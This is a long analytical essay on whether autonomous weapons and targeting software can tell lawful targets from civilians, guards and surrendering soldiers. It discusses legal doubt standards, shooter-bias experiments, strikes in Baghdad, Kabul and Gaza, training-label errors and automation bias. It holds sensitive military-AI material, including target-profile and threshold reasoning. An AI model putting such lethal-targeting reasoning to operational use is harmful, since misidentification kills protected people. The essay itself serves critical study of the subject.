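The third premise is true only in some places. Imagine a village at the front from which most civilians have fled. In a month, 500 people pass the camera. Of these, 490 are enemy soldiers in uniform, of whom 480 are fit to fight and ten are wounded or surrendering. The other ten people are civilians in ordinary clothes. A perfect recogniser of enemy uniforms would match all 490 soldiers, and 480 of them, or 98%, would be lawful targets.

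Suppose 10,000 people pass the camera in a city in one month. Fifty are fighters and lawful targets, and ten of those fighters carry rifles openly. Another 90 people carry long guns as guards, police officers or shopkeepers. A system that recognised long guns perfectly would match 100 people, 90 of them protected from attack, and would miss 40 fighters.

The software would still classify 9,870 of the 10,000 people correctly, or 98.7%, because nearly all of them are unarmed civilians whom it does not match. A camera that never matched anyone would be correct for 99.5%. "Often wrong" in the critics' conclusion must therefore refer to the people the camera picks out and the fighters it is supposed to find, not to the crowd as a whole.

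In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, an article on how robots might recognise surrender, Sparrow (2015) suggests that a robot could find enemy troops by looking for a human-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This might work well in the village, but in the city it would find the same 100 people as the camera. Sparrow expected that robots would not be able to tell insurgents from civilians in cities for many years.

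The critics' claim that the profile will both miss fighters and match civilians is true only of broad profiles such as "person with a long gun". If two of the 50 fighters carry rocket launchers and no civilian does, a profile of "person with a rocket launcher" would match only those two and miss the other 48. The gun would then be of little use as a sentry, although a soldier might still want the alert.

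### Wood's reply to the critics

A camera that makes many mistakes can still have lawful uses. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics misread the rule of distinction, which governs attacks rather than weapons. Armies may use bombs lawfully even though a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a cleaner. The commander must know how a weapon fails and use it only where those failures will not cause unlawful harm.

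Wood gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work there, and he supposes that the building is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the attacker must choose the drone, because the law requires attackers to minimise harm to civilians.

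One objection is that the bomb would kill the cleaner by accident, whereas the drone would select him as a target. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. It carries out a process for the attacker, who is aiming at the command centre in both cases.

This answer is somewhat persuasive for the building, which is itself a lawful target, but it does not apply to a gun watching an inhabited street. The street is not a military objective, so any lawful targets must be among the individual people who walk down it. The drone at the command centre also replaces a bomb that would kill every civilian in the building, whereas the gun may replace a sentry who can decide not to shoot.

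Wood accepts much of the critics' case when he discusses wars against fighters without uniforms. He writes that telling fighters from civilians when no fighting is going on is probably impossible in practice for both machines and soldiers. He would therefore treat everyone as a civilian until they visibly take part in hostilities. The software would check whether a person is armed and whether he is using the weapon in a way that makes him a lawful target, such as by pointing it at friendly troops. Wood admits that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by telephone and people who lay bombs are hard to detect. A cautious system would not attack them without conclusive evidence.

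Wood's reply shows that the critics' argument does not justify calling every autonomous weapon unlawful, and that the two kinds of error differ in law. Shooting the farmer may be a crime, while letting the fighter in jeans walk past breaks no rule. But the reply does not show that the armed-soldier image works in a city, because it replaces that profile, which relies on how people look, with one that relies on what they do.

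Someone openly firing a weapon is easier to recognise than a member of a group, but the system must also identify whom the person is shooting at and why. Under the ICRC's guidance, civilians are not taking part in hostilities when they use necessary and proportionate force to defend themselves against soldiers who are looting, raping or murdering, and neither are police who exchange fire with bank robbers. The wedding guests are not attacking anyone. A gun that fires only at people shooting at the post it guards avoids most of these mistakes, but the attacker gets the first shot. The gun must also keep checking until it fires, in case the attacker has dropped his rifle.

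Wood also relies on a principle from the trial of German generals after the Second World War, that courts must judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A pilot who cannot see that a man on the ground is helpless may therefore act lawfully in firing at him, while a soldier a few metres away would not. The principle could seem to reward an army for relying on an armed camera with a blurred picture instead of a good sentry, since the army would then be responsible for less. The duty to take all feasible precautions partly prevents this, because an army that could have posted a sentry cannot defend itself simply by saying that the camera's picture was poor.

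### The soldier with his hands up

Unlike the farmer and the guard, a surrendering soldier belongs to the enemy's forces and was a lawful target a moment earlier. Sparrow thinks that recognising his surrender means recognising that he intends to stop fighting, to show this to the enemy, and to make it so plain that only a negligent or unreasonable enemy could miss it. The signals vary between countries and kinds of unit. Some soldiers also pretend to surrender, so Sparrow thinks a robot would have to tell real intentions from false ones. He grants that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could do all this in principle.

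Wood replies that the law requires only that the soldier clearly express his intention to surrender. His enemies do not have to guess what he secretly wants. The usual signals, such as putting down a weapon and raising both hands, also make it harder for him to fight. Machines can recognise signals like these, and Wood notes that designers have already built this ability into some weapons.

Wood's argument is more convincing when the signal of surrender is clear. Pretended surrender is a problem only if the designer wants the gun to shoot the pretenders. A gun that spared everyone with raised hands would not need to detect pretence, though enemies could exploit this by keeping their hands up until they were past it. Unclear signals, such as a man waving one arm because the other is broken, favour Sparrow's argument. A human sentry might misread him too, but could shout to him and wait.

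### How much doubt the law allows

The First Additional Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. An ICRC commentary says that even slight doubt obliges those planning an attack to ask for more information. Many lawyers consider this unrealistic, since soldiers in war nearly always have some doubt about who someone is.

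Sari compares the standards in national military manuals. The last column of the table shows how each standard applies to an invented case, a man on a roof with a telephone who is 60% likely to be a spotter for enemy mortars.

| Country | Standard in the manual | May soldiers attack the man on the roof? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | He gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" | Probably not, since a 40% chance that he is a civilian seems substantial |
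| Norway | He must be more likely than not to be a lawful target | He passes this test |
| France | There must be "reasonable certainty" that he is a valid target | No |
| United States | The attacker must honestly believe it in good faith, and "mere speculation" is not enough | It depends on what the attacker believes and why |

Only Norway's standard converts easily into a number, 51%, and this is a minimum that does not oblige anyone to shoot. But if an army set its software to fire at that level, about 49 of every 100 people it shot at that score would be legally protected from attack, even if the scores were accurate. The software would apply the standard to everyone who passed the camera, while an officer applies it to one person at a time and may meet few borderline cases in a whole war.

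France's standard must be met twice, first when analysts study the target and again before anyone engages it. An armed camera that fires by itself would have to make the second check alone. Under the American standard, the officer who switches on the gun would need an honest belief about people he has not yet seen.

Sari thinks the certainty that soldiers need depends on how much they would gain by attacking and how much harm a mistake would do, so it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. The man on the roof may be directing fire that will kill a platoon in the next minute, or he may be one of several possible spotters on a quiet afternoon. An officer can demand more evidence in the second case. Software applies the same threshold in both cases unless somebody has programmed the threshold to change and decided what should change it.

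The four standards lead to different answers about the man on the roof, but to the same answer about the city street in the earlier example. There, a person with a long gun has only a 10% chance of being a lawful target. That is far below Norway's minimum and reasonable certainty, and it leaves substantial doubt. An American officer who knew the figures could not honestly believe that the next match would be a fighter. In the evacuated village, where the figure is 98%, the profile might meet all four standards, but it would still match the ten men who were wounded or surrendering. Anyone who could recognise their condition would have to spare them, however high the percentage.

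## Misidentification by people and by machines

The usual alternative to an armed camera is a person with a gun, and people misidentify targets too. Psychologists began testing this in the laboratory after New York police killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed 22-year-old West African immigrant, in February 1999. Four plain-clothes officers looking for a rape suspect ordered him not to move. When he reached into his pocket, they fired 41 shots, 19 of which hit him.

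### The shoot-or-hold experiments

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues used a video game to simulate a police officer's decision whether to shoot. Forty students viewed photographs of places such as parks and hotel entrances, in which a young Black or white man suddenly appeared holding an object. They had to press "shoot" if it was a gun and "don't shoot" if it was a can, camera, phone or wallet. Each student had 80 turns, with 850 milliseconds to respond in each.

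Players won 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. The larger penalty roughly imitated an officer's fear of being killed. If *p* is the chance that the man has a gun, shooting earns 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) points on average and holding fire earns 5(1 − *p*) − 40*p*. These are equal when *p* is one third, so a player who wanted points should have shot anyone who seemed more likely than that to be armed. Whoever sets the threshold on an armed camera makes a similar choice about how to weigh shooting an unarmed person against failing to shoot an armed one.

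The students shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds faster than armed white men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white ones. They made few mistakes. In a second experiment, with 44 students, the researchers cut the time allowed for each decision to 630 milliseconds, and the bias appeared in errors rather than speed. Players shot about 16% of the unarmed Black men and 12% of the unarmed white men. They failed to shoot 12% of the armed white men and 7% of the armed Black men.

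Such errors could mean that players saw the objects less clearly in Black men's hands, or that they needed less evidence before shooting. Correll and his team tested these explanations using signal detection theory, which uses both kinds of error to estimate how well someone distinguishes guns from other objects and how much evidence he needs before shooting. The students distinguished guns from other objects equally well whoever held them, but needed less evidence to shoot Black men. In a third experiment, a player's bias varied with how violent he thought American culture makes Black people seem, but not with his own prejudice. A fourth experiment found equal bias in Black and white players.

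The difference for unarmed men in the second experiment was no longer significant when the researchers put back six pictures that had fooled unusually many players. More than 90% of the players had shot the unarmed man in one picture, and in another, a stripe on a man's shorts could be mistaken for a gun.

For *The turban effect*, Unkelbach, Forgas and Denson (2008) edited photographs of 16 American prisoners so that each person appeared both bareheaded and in a white turban or hijab, holding a gun or else a mug or bottle. Sixty-six students in Sydney had 800 milliseconds to decide whether to shoot, and 59 answered in time often enough to be counted. On a scale where 1 means no bias and lower numbers mean a greater readiness to shoot, they scored 0.87 for people in headgear and 0.94 for the same people without it. They were also slightly worse at telling guns from mugs when the person wore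 headgear. The bias was strongest against darker-skinned men in turbans.

The researchers had also used fake emails to make some students happy and others angry. Angry students were somewhat readier to shoot everybody, while happy ones showed the largest bias against people in headgear. In this experiment, the stereotype affected the shooting even without anger, which weakens the argument, often made by defenders of autonomous weapons, that machines do not get angry.

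Later work confirms a bias but is less clear about which mistakes it causes. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies in 2015 and, according to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, found the same differences in speed and a lower threshold for shooting Black targets. Players in American states with looser gun laws also shot more unarmed Black men. Mekawi told NPR (2015) that people who consider themselves unprejudiced may still show the bias in split-second decisions.

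Results for police officers are mixed. Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, review studies that found a bias among officers, studies that found none, and some in which officers favoured Black suspects. Their own first experiment, with 330 German police and civilians and a response limit of 630 milliseconds, found no bias against Arab men, but two others with a limit of 850 milliseconds found one. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026), 208 German officers and 237 civilians responded more quickly and accurately when an armed man looked Arab, but showed no significant difference for unarmed men. *Pulling away from the trigger*, a large American study, reports the same pattern for Black and white targets. The evidence that stereotypes make people shoot more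 unarmed men is therefore weaker than the evidence that they make people shoot armed men more readily.

Practice seems to help people tell who is armed. Fleming and Porter (2021), in *Shooter Bias in a Weapon Identification Task*, found that police officers reacted faster and shot fewer unarmed people than military cadets, veterans or civilians. A review of eye-tracking research, *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, links accurate decisions to where officers look. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect had increased the share of their gaze on his hand from 18% to 71%.

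Extra time helps even more. Correll's players made mistakes on about 4% of their turns when they had 850 milliseconds to respond and about 12% when they had 630. These were different groups of players, but the extra fifth of a second probably accounts for most of the gap. If a weapon doesn't have to fire immediately, waiting could prevent many mistakes, whether a person or a program controls it.

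All these games leave out specification error. Everyone with a gun is an enemy whom the player should shoot. There are no armed guards, policemen or surrendering soldiers, so a perfect score shows only that the player can recognise a gun.

### Baghdad, July 2007

Soldiers have to judge who a person is as well as what he is carrying. On 12 July 2007 the crews of two American Apache helicopters killed about a dozen people in Baghdad, among them the Reuters photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen and his assistant Saeed Chmagh. The crews were supporting ground troops under fire nearby. *Killings of Iraqi journalists*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the military inquiry found the crews had identified "with reasonable certainty" military-age males with weapons within 300 feet of the troops, and had met every requirement for opening fire.

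The US Army's *Investigation into Civilian Casualties Resulting from an Engagement on 12 July 2007* (2010) includes a still from the gun camera with labels pointing to a rifle and a grenade launcher. Another still, taken 27 seconds later, shows a man at the corner of a wall with a "probable telephoto lens". Troops who reached the scene photographed an AK-47, an RPG-7 launcher and a Canon camera. So on the army's account, some of the men were armed, and the crews mistook a photographer for another armed man. NewsOne's report that the supposed grenade launcher was really a long camera lens covers only part of what the inquiry recorded.

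Mistaking the lens for a weapon was a recognition error. But the crews also defined a threat by three proxies: being a man of fighting age, having a weapon, and being close to the fighting. A journalist walking with armed men meets two of these criteria even if he carries nothing. The investigators applied part of this definition too, captioning a picture of the van that came for the wounded "3 Military Aged Males, Including Driver". Collecting a wounded man does not by itself make anyone a lawful target. Later stills show soldiers carrying a wounded girl and a wounded boy from the van.

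The crew also lacked information about journalists in the area. The investigating officer recommended telling troops when journalists were working near them, and encouraging or requiring journalists to wear identifying vests. A vest would help only if the crew could recognise it from the air, but knowing that journalists were in the neighbourhood might have made them look again at the man by the wall.

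### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication.

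Analysts had watched the car for about eight hours, after intelligence reports that attackers would use a white Corolla. They correctly recognised most of the objects they saw, including the car, a bag and the containers that Ahmadi and his colleagues loaded. But they thought the containers were explosives, and reporters later concluded that they held water. Even if software had labelled every object correctly, the analysts would still have suspected explosives.

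The surrounding information was misleading in this case, and the long observation that is supposed to supply context did not correct it. Each ordinary errand looked like another step in a plot. The people watching also missed a child who was visible in the video near the car about two minutes before the launch. Said thought a viewer would notice the child only if looking for one.

### The aid convoy in Gaza, April 2024

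Israeli drone operators killed seven workers from World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, on 1 April 2024 by striking their three cars one after another. The Israeli army's inquiry reported that its forces had earlier seen a gunman on one of the lorries the cars were escorting. An operator then mistook an aid worker's bag for a rifle.

The charity had given the army its route in advance, but the people directing the strikes did not know that the cars belonged to the charity. The drone's camera could not pick out the logos on the car roofs at night. The army dismissed two officers and said that the strikes had seriously violated its procedures.

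Better recognition might have saved lives here, because the bag helped persuade the operators that there were fighters in the cars. But the gunman on the lorry could have been guarding the food, and a real rifle in one of the cars could also have belonged to a guard. Treating the passengers as fighters because of one weapon was a fault in the definition of a threat. The simplest remedy was to tell the operators the route, which would have identified the cars whatever the camera showed.

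### Afghanistan, August 2009

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst. Twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly cost another his sight.

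The definition was sound, since enemy fighters in a firefight are lawful targets. Ramos does not explain exactly why the location was wrong, so it is unclear whether somebody misread a figure on the ridge or lost track of where the other Rangers were. Agreement between the sources gave him confidence, but they may not have been independent. Men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to mistake movement for the enemy.

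Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close combat, because software can compute but cannot judge. His story gives that conclusion limited support, since a trained officer made the decision and got it wrong. It better supports his more modest point that a system comparing the reports and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. Ramos would have a machine inform the officer, who would still make the decision.

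### The petrol station at Zaporizhzhia

People made most of the known misidentifications because they have made nearly all the targeting decisions so far. In the clearest public case of software choosing the target in an attack that killed civilians, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student.

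According to Outlook India's (2026) summary of a *New York Times* investigation into the attack, people who examined the wreckage identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer, and software that appeared to select a target by visual recognition. Digital Trends reports that Ukrainian officials said the code showed which types of object its makers had trained it to recognise and attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that the drone had cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator.

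The investigators infer from this that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone was targeting objects rather than people. It failed to reach its target and exploded nearby.

Russia has not confirmed any of this, and the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, specialists and forensic examiners. The missing antenna is weaker evidence than the code, because a drone flying to stored coordinates would not need one either. The code shows what the software could look for, but not what it selected that day. A miss also does not prove a recognition error, since the drone could have found the tanks and then steered badly.

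Perfect recognition might not have saved anyone, because a profile of "propane tank" contains nothing about the customers beside it, and a hit on the tanks could have killed more people than the miss did. Operators had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city. Whether that was lawful depends on facts no onboard camera could establish, such as whether the station supplied the army and how many civilians the operators expected there.

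According to an account that emerged on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian forces allegedly used ten "Terminator" drones that lost their communications link, then found and attacked targets by themselves, killing Russian soldiers. Homeland Security News Wire attributes the account to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. It is technically plausible, but one developer's word is weak evidence, and he has an interest in the reputation of such drones. The account also omits the target profile. The drones might have looked for human figures, uniforms or vehicles with soldiers inside, and without knowing which, nobody can say whether they would have attacked a farmer or a man with his hands up.

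According to Digital Trends, Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister said those tests killed no civilians.

### How well machines recognise weapons

The most useful public comparison between people and software concerns tanks. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Project Maven's software. In snow, the software's accuracy fell below about 30%. Image models have improved a lot since then, so the software may well match the soldiers' accuracy now.

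People with weapons are harder to recognise than tanks, mainly because they are smaller. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a 90-centimetre rifle held side-on spans about 75 pixels at 20 metres. At 200 metres it spans seven or eight, as does a pipe of the same length. A better model can make more use of the person's posture and movements, but it cannot recover details the camera never recorded. Zooming in restores detail but narrows the field of view.

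A commander would need to know how often the army's software mistakes a bag, a lens or a mop for a weapon, and how much more often it does so in smoke, at dusk or when a parked car hides half the person. Armies do not seem to have published these figures.

### Trabucco and Heller's case for comparing

Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, who study military technology and law at the University of Copenhagen, think the debate about autonomous weapons has skipped its central question, whether machines can follow the law of war better than soldiers do. Both sides agree that this matters, but in *Beyond the Ban* Trabucco and Heller complain that critics list the failings of machines and rarely look at those of soldiers. They think machines may eventually follow the law better, at least in some kinds of combat.

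They draw partly on the roboticist Ron Arkin. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can gather more information before firing, even if it risks being destroyed while it waits. It can have better sensors than a person and combine their data faster. It doesn't get tired or frightened, and in Arkin's view it doesn't ignore facts that contradict its expectations.

The other half of Trabucco and Heller's argument comes from psychology. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and stress all impair soldiers' performance. Tank gunners identify vehicles less accurately when they have to listen to their commander at the same time. Soldiers expecting the enemy tend to see an unknown vehicle as hostile, and in one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns. Trabucco and Heller also cite a finding that misidentification caused nearly half of the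 civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan.

Their most striking figure comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces lost 35 Bradley fighting vehicles and Abrams tanks, 27 of them (77%) to their own fire. The share is so high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight. It is not the rate at which American gunners misidentified vehicles, which would also depend on how many friendly vehicles they saw and left alone. The Afghan figure has the same limitation.

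Arkin's point about self-preservation also applies better to some machines than to others. A scouting robot can wait and risk being destroyed, but if a gun guarding a post waits, the soldiers asleep behind it may die. The point about expectations looks doubtful for software trained on pictures, because image models learn stereotypes too.

Trabucco and Heller describe two scenarios. In one, a civilian truck carrying building supplies is in an area where enemy forces operate. In the other, women are cutting grass with metal sickles where the enemy has attacked before. To spare the women, a soldier or machine must recognise their clothes as civilian, find no distinctive sign of an armed group, see that they are cutting grass rather than digging a position, and tell the sickles from rifles.

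A machine with good sensors might well do better than a soldier at all four of these tasks, especially if the soldier has been awake for thirty hours. The truck is harder for both, because even if software recognises the planks and cement, they look the same whether they are going to a school or a bunker. The machine's advantage is therefore likely to be greatest where the main difficulty is recognition, and smaller where the answer depends on someone's identity or intentions.

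### What a fair comparison would need

Trabucco and Heller propose comparing machines with soldiers in six steps for each legal rule. Researchers would list the mental tasks that the rule requires, measure how well machines perform them and estimate how they will improve. They would then do the same for soldiers and map the situations in which each does better. Trabucco and Heller wrote that no systematic comparison existed, and nobody seems to have published one since. The figures for tanks cover only one of the tasks, and the shooting games compare people only with other people.

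A convincing trial could use actors in a mock town, because the testers would then know everyone's role. Most would play ordinary residents, and a few would play fighters, some without visible weapons. Others would play guards, police officers, medics, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Soldiers and software would watch the same streets, by day and night, with the same reports about who is in the area. The soldiers should be tired and under pressure, as real sentries are, and free to shout a warning or radio for information if a real sentry could. Testers would also need a third group, soldiers advised by the software, because most armies use it that way and people may trust the advice too much.

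Like Correll's team, testers would have to measure the ability to tell fighters from civilians separately from the threshold for firing. A gun that shot half as many civilians as the soldiers did might be better at recognising them, or it might fire less often and let more fighters through. Testers could settle this by running the software at several thresholds and comparing how many civilians it and the soldiers shoot when both miss the same share of fighters.

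Such a trial would be large. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot 1% of the protected people they meet and the machine shoots 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 4,700 separate encounters with protected people for the soldiers and another 4,700 for the machine. Recorded scenes would make this affordable, though the people in them could not react when a soldier shouts. Having twenty actors walk past the same camera 235 times each would produce enough encounters but much less evidence, because the software might make the same mistake about the same actor every time.

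## How a wrong definition spreads

Engineers usually test image software only against labels. They set some of the labelled pictures aside before training, run the finished model on them and count how often its answers match the labels. Annotators have normally labelled the training and test pictures using the same instructions. If they marked every man with a rifle and a camouflage jacket as an enemy soldier, the test counts the model as correct whenever it does the same, even if the man is a hunter. In a mock town, by contrast, testers would know who was playing a fighter and who was playing a shopkeeper.

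### Shared labels

Testing a model on new pictures exposes whether it has only memorised its training examples, but not whether the annotators applied the same misconception when labelling both the training and the test pictures.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, point out that the best models often outperform people when the test data closely match the training data. Test pictures that match this closely probably have the same faults in their labels as the training pictures.

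Rare cases are another problem. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (August 2025) draws on a literature review, five interviews and a workshop with 15 experts. The workshop discussed a hypothetical weapon that would circle like the Harpy and hold its fire if it detected arms raised above the head, but could overlook other gestures of surrender. SIPRI adds that data sets often contain few examples of people surrendering, because surrender is rare. The fault would therefore barely affect the score in a test based on such data. If five of 10,000 test pictures show somebody surrendering and the software gets all five wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points.

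### An invented street

Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera, and 100 of them are lawful targets. Thirty of those 100 match the armed-soldier image, and so do 200 people who are not lawful targets, such as guards, hunters and boys in surplus jackets. These figures and the two detectors in the table are invented. One detector recognises the image perfectly. The other detects it 95% of the time and gives a false alarm on 1% of people who do not match it.

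| | People | Alerts, perfect detector | Alerts, ordinary detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets who match the image | 30 | 30 | 28.5 |
| Lawful targets who do not | 70 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Other people who match the image | 200 | 200 | 190 |
| Other people who do not | 9,700 | 0 | 97 |
| Total | 10,000 | 230 | about 316 |

Engineers describe such results by precision, the share of alerts that are right, and recall, the share of targets that the system finds. The perfect detector raises 230 alerts, of which 30 are right, so its precision is 13%. It finds 30 of the 100 targets, so its recall is 30%. The ordinary detector raises about 316 alerts, of which about 29 are right, so its precision is 9% and its recall is 29%.

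The test report for the ordinary detector would still give 95% and 99%. Both figures are accurate, because the software detects 95% of the people who match the image and leaves 99% of the others alone. If someone relabelled the same test pictures by who was a lawful target, the score would fall sharply without any change to the software.

A test in which half the pictures match the image would make the software look even better, with a precision of 99%. On the street, only 69% of its alerts would be for people who match the image, and only 9% would be for lawful targets.

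Even a detector that made no recognition errors would raise precision here only from 9% to 13% and recall from 29% to 30%. Most of the gain is in precision, because the detector would stop flagging the 97 people who look nothing like soldiers. To find the other 70 fighters, the army would need a different definition.

SIPRI leaves missed fighters out of its analysis because, it argues, missing them poses no humanitarian risk. That conclusion seems hasty. An army that discovers its cameras are missing 70 fighters in every 100 may respond by lowering the alert threshold or adding "man of fighting age" to the profile, and most of the extra alerts would be for civilians. This argument is untested, because no army has published the history of a target profile in enough detail.

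### The same pictures in another war

Labelled combat footage is expensive and hard to get, so armies and companies share it. In March 2026 Ukraine offered its allies access to millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. In August Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers AI Labs, the platform that holds the data. The images show infantry as well as tanks, artillery and drones, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the data help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. This figure appears to be recall, and the ministry doesn't give the precision, which would show how many of the alerts were wrong.

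American companies want such footage too. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence, the start-up that won the Pentagon's large labelling contract, plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of it.

Near the front in Ukraine, both armies wear uniforms and many civilians have left, so an annotator who labels a man in a helmet "infantry" will usually be right. If another army bought a model trained on these labels for use in a city where an armed group fights in jeans, the model would still use the old definition. It would label men in helmets and camouflage "infantry", though they might now be police officers and security guards.

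There is good evidence that software gets worse at recognition when its surroundings change. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that in 2021 the Air Force took an experimental program trained to find a single missile from a slanting angle and tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called it "confidently wrong". This was an early system for finding missiles, and today's models handle new angles better. The test is evidence only about recognition. There is a strong argument that a definition of a fighter also goes wrong when it is moved to another war, but no one has published a measurement of this.

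A definition can also go out of date while it is used in the same country. Conditions can change during a war until the training data no longer fit them, which SIPRI calls data drift. Its example is disability, which can rise from about 16% of a population in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. Software trained on few examples of wheelchairs might then fail to detect many of the civilians near a target. Habits can also differ between neighbours. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo imagine a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy in a place where migrant workers commonly use them.

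### One model in many weapons

Human sentries don't all make the same mistakes. If each sentry has a one in ten chance of mistaking a hunter for a fighter, and the sentries judge independently, a hunter who must walk past ten posts gets past all of them without a mistake only 35% of the time. If the sentries are replaced by copies of one model that misclassifies one hunter in ten, and always classifies the same man the same way, nine hunters in ten get past every post safely and the tenth is in danger at all of them.

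So copying a model doesn't necessarily make things worse for the average hunter, but it does when the fault is in the definition. If the profile is "person with a long gun", every copy will match every hunter. The army also loses the warning it would get from sentries who disagree. An officer who hears that nine sentries let a man through and the tenth shot him has a reason to ask questions. If ten cameras with the same profile all flag him, their agreement looks like confirmation.

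Identical programs give identical answers to identical pictures. Cameras at different posts record different pictures, so their recognition errors will vary somewhat, but they will all use the same definition of a threat. One advantage of copying is that an army can correct every post with one update once somebody has noticed the mistake.

Buying from several companies may not provide independent assessments either. Up to 12 British defence firms can train models on Ukraine's platform, which holds about five million frames of combat footage, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. The data never leave the protected system where the firms work, which keeps military secrets safe but makes it harder for outsiders to check the labels. If those labels contain a misconception, twelve rival products could all learn it. It is a plausible guess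 that the products will make the same mistakes, and testers could check by showing all twelve the same pictures.

A small error in a shared definition can produce many wrong targets when the definition is used at scale. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, about 340 a day, in the first 38 days of the war on Iran, with the Maven Smart System in use, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If a shared definition had been wrong for 1% of them, it would have produced 130 wrong targets. The real share is unknown, and so is the number of targets the software proposed. Bruun and Bo argue that such speed also leaves people less time to notice a bias. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* goes further and describes a pattern of more attacks with "scant human evaluation".

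### The person who checks the alert

Armies and companies often answer these worries by pointing to a human operator. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said a person makes the final decision to strike. In September 2026, however, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

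A conscientious operator on the invented street might look hard at all 316 alerts and dismiss everyone who does not match the armed-soldier image. He would remove the 97 false alarms, along with perhaps one fighter whom the software had flagged by luck. About 219 alerts would remain, of which 28 or 29 would be right, so precision would be back at 13%, the limit for a perfect detector. To do better, he would need to know who these people are, which he can't tell by looking at the same picture again.

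That operator was careful. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It can lead someone to act on a wrong alert, or to miss a danger because there is no alert.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied the first kind of mistake with a simulated drone. Participants saw eight grey images in succession, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

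In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their answer 58% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, which was online, the 423 participants changed their answer 67% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. They were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill on a machine's advice.

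The participants were not soldiers, and the task tested memory more than recognition. They were only about 55% confident at first and could not look again. The experiment is good evidence that people follow a machine when they are unsure, but we can infer little from it about a trained sentry with a clear picture.

Training and familiarity with the task seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Of the nine, those that used experts and realistic tasks found a much weaker bias.

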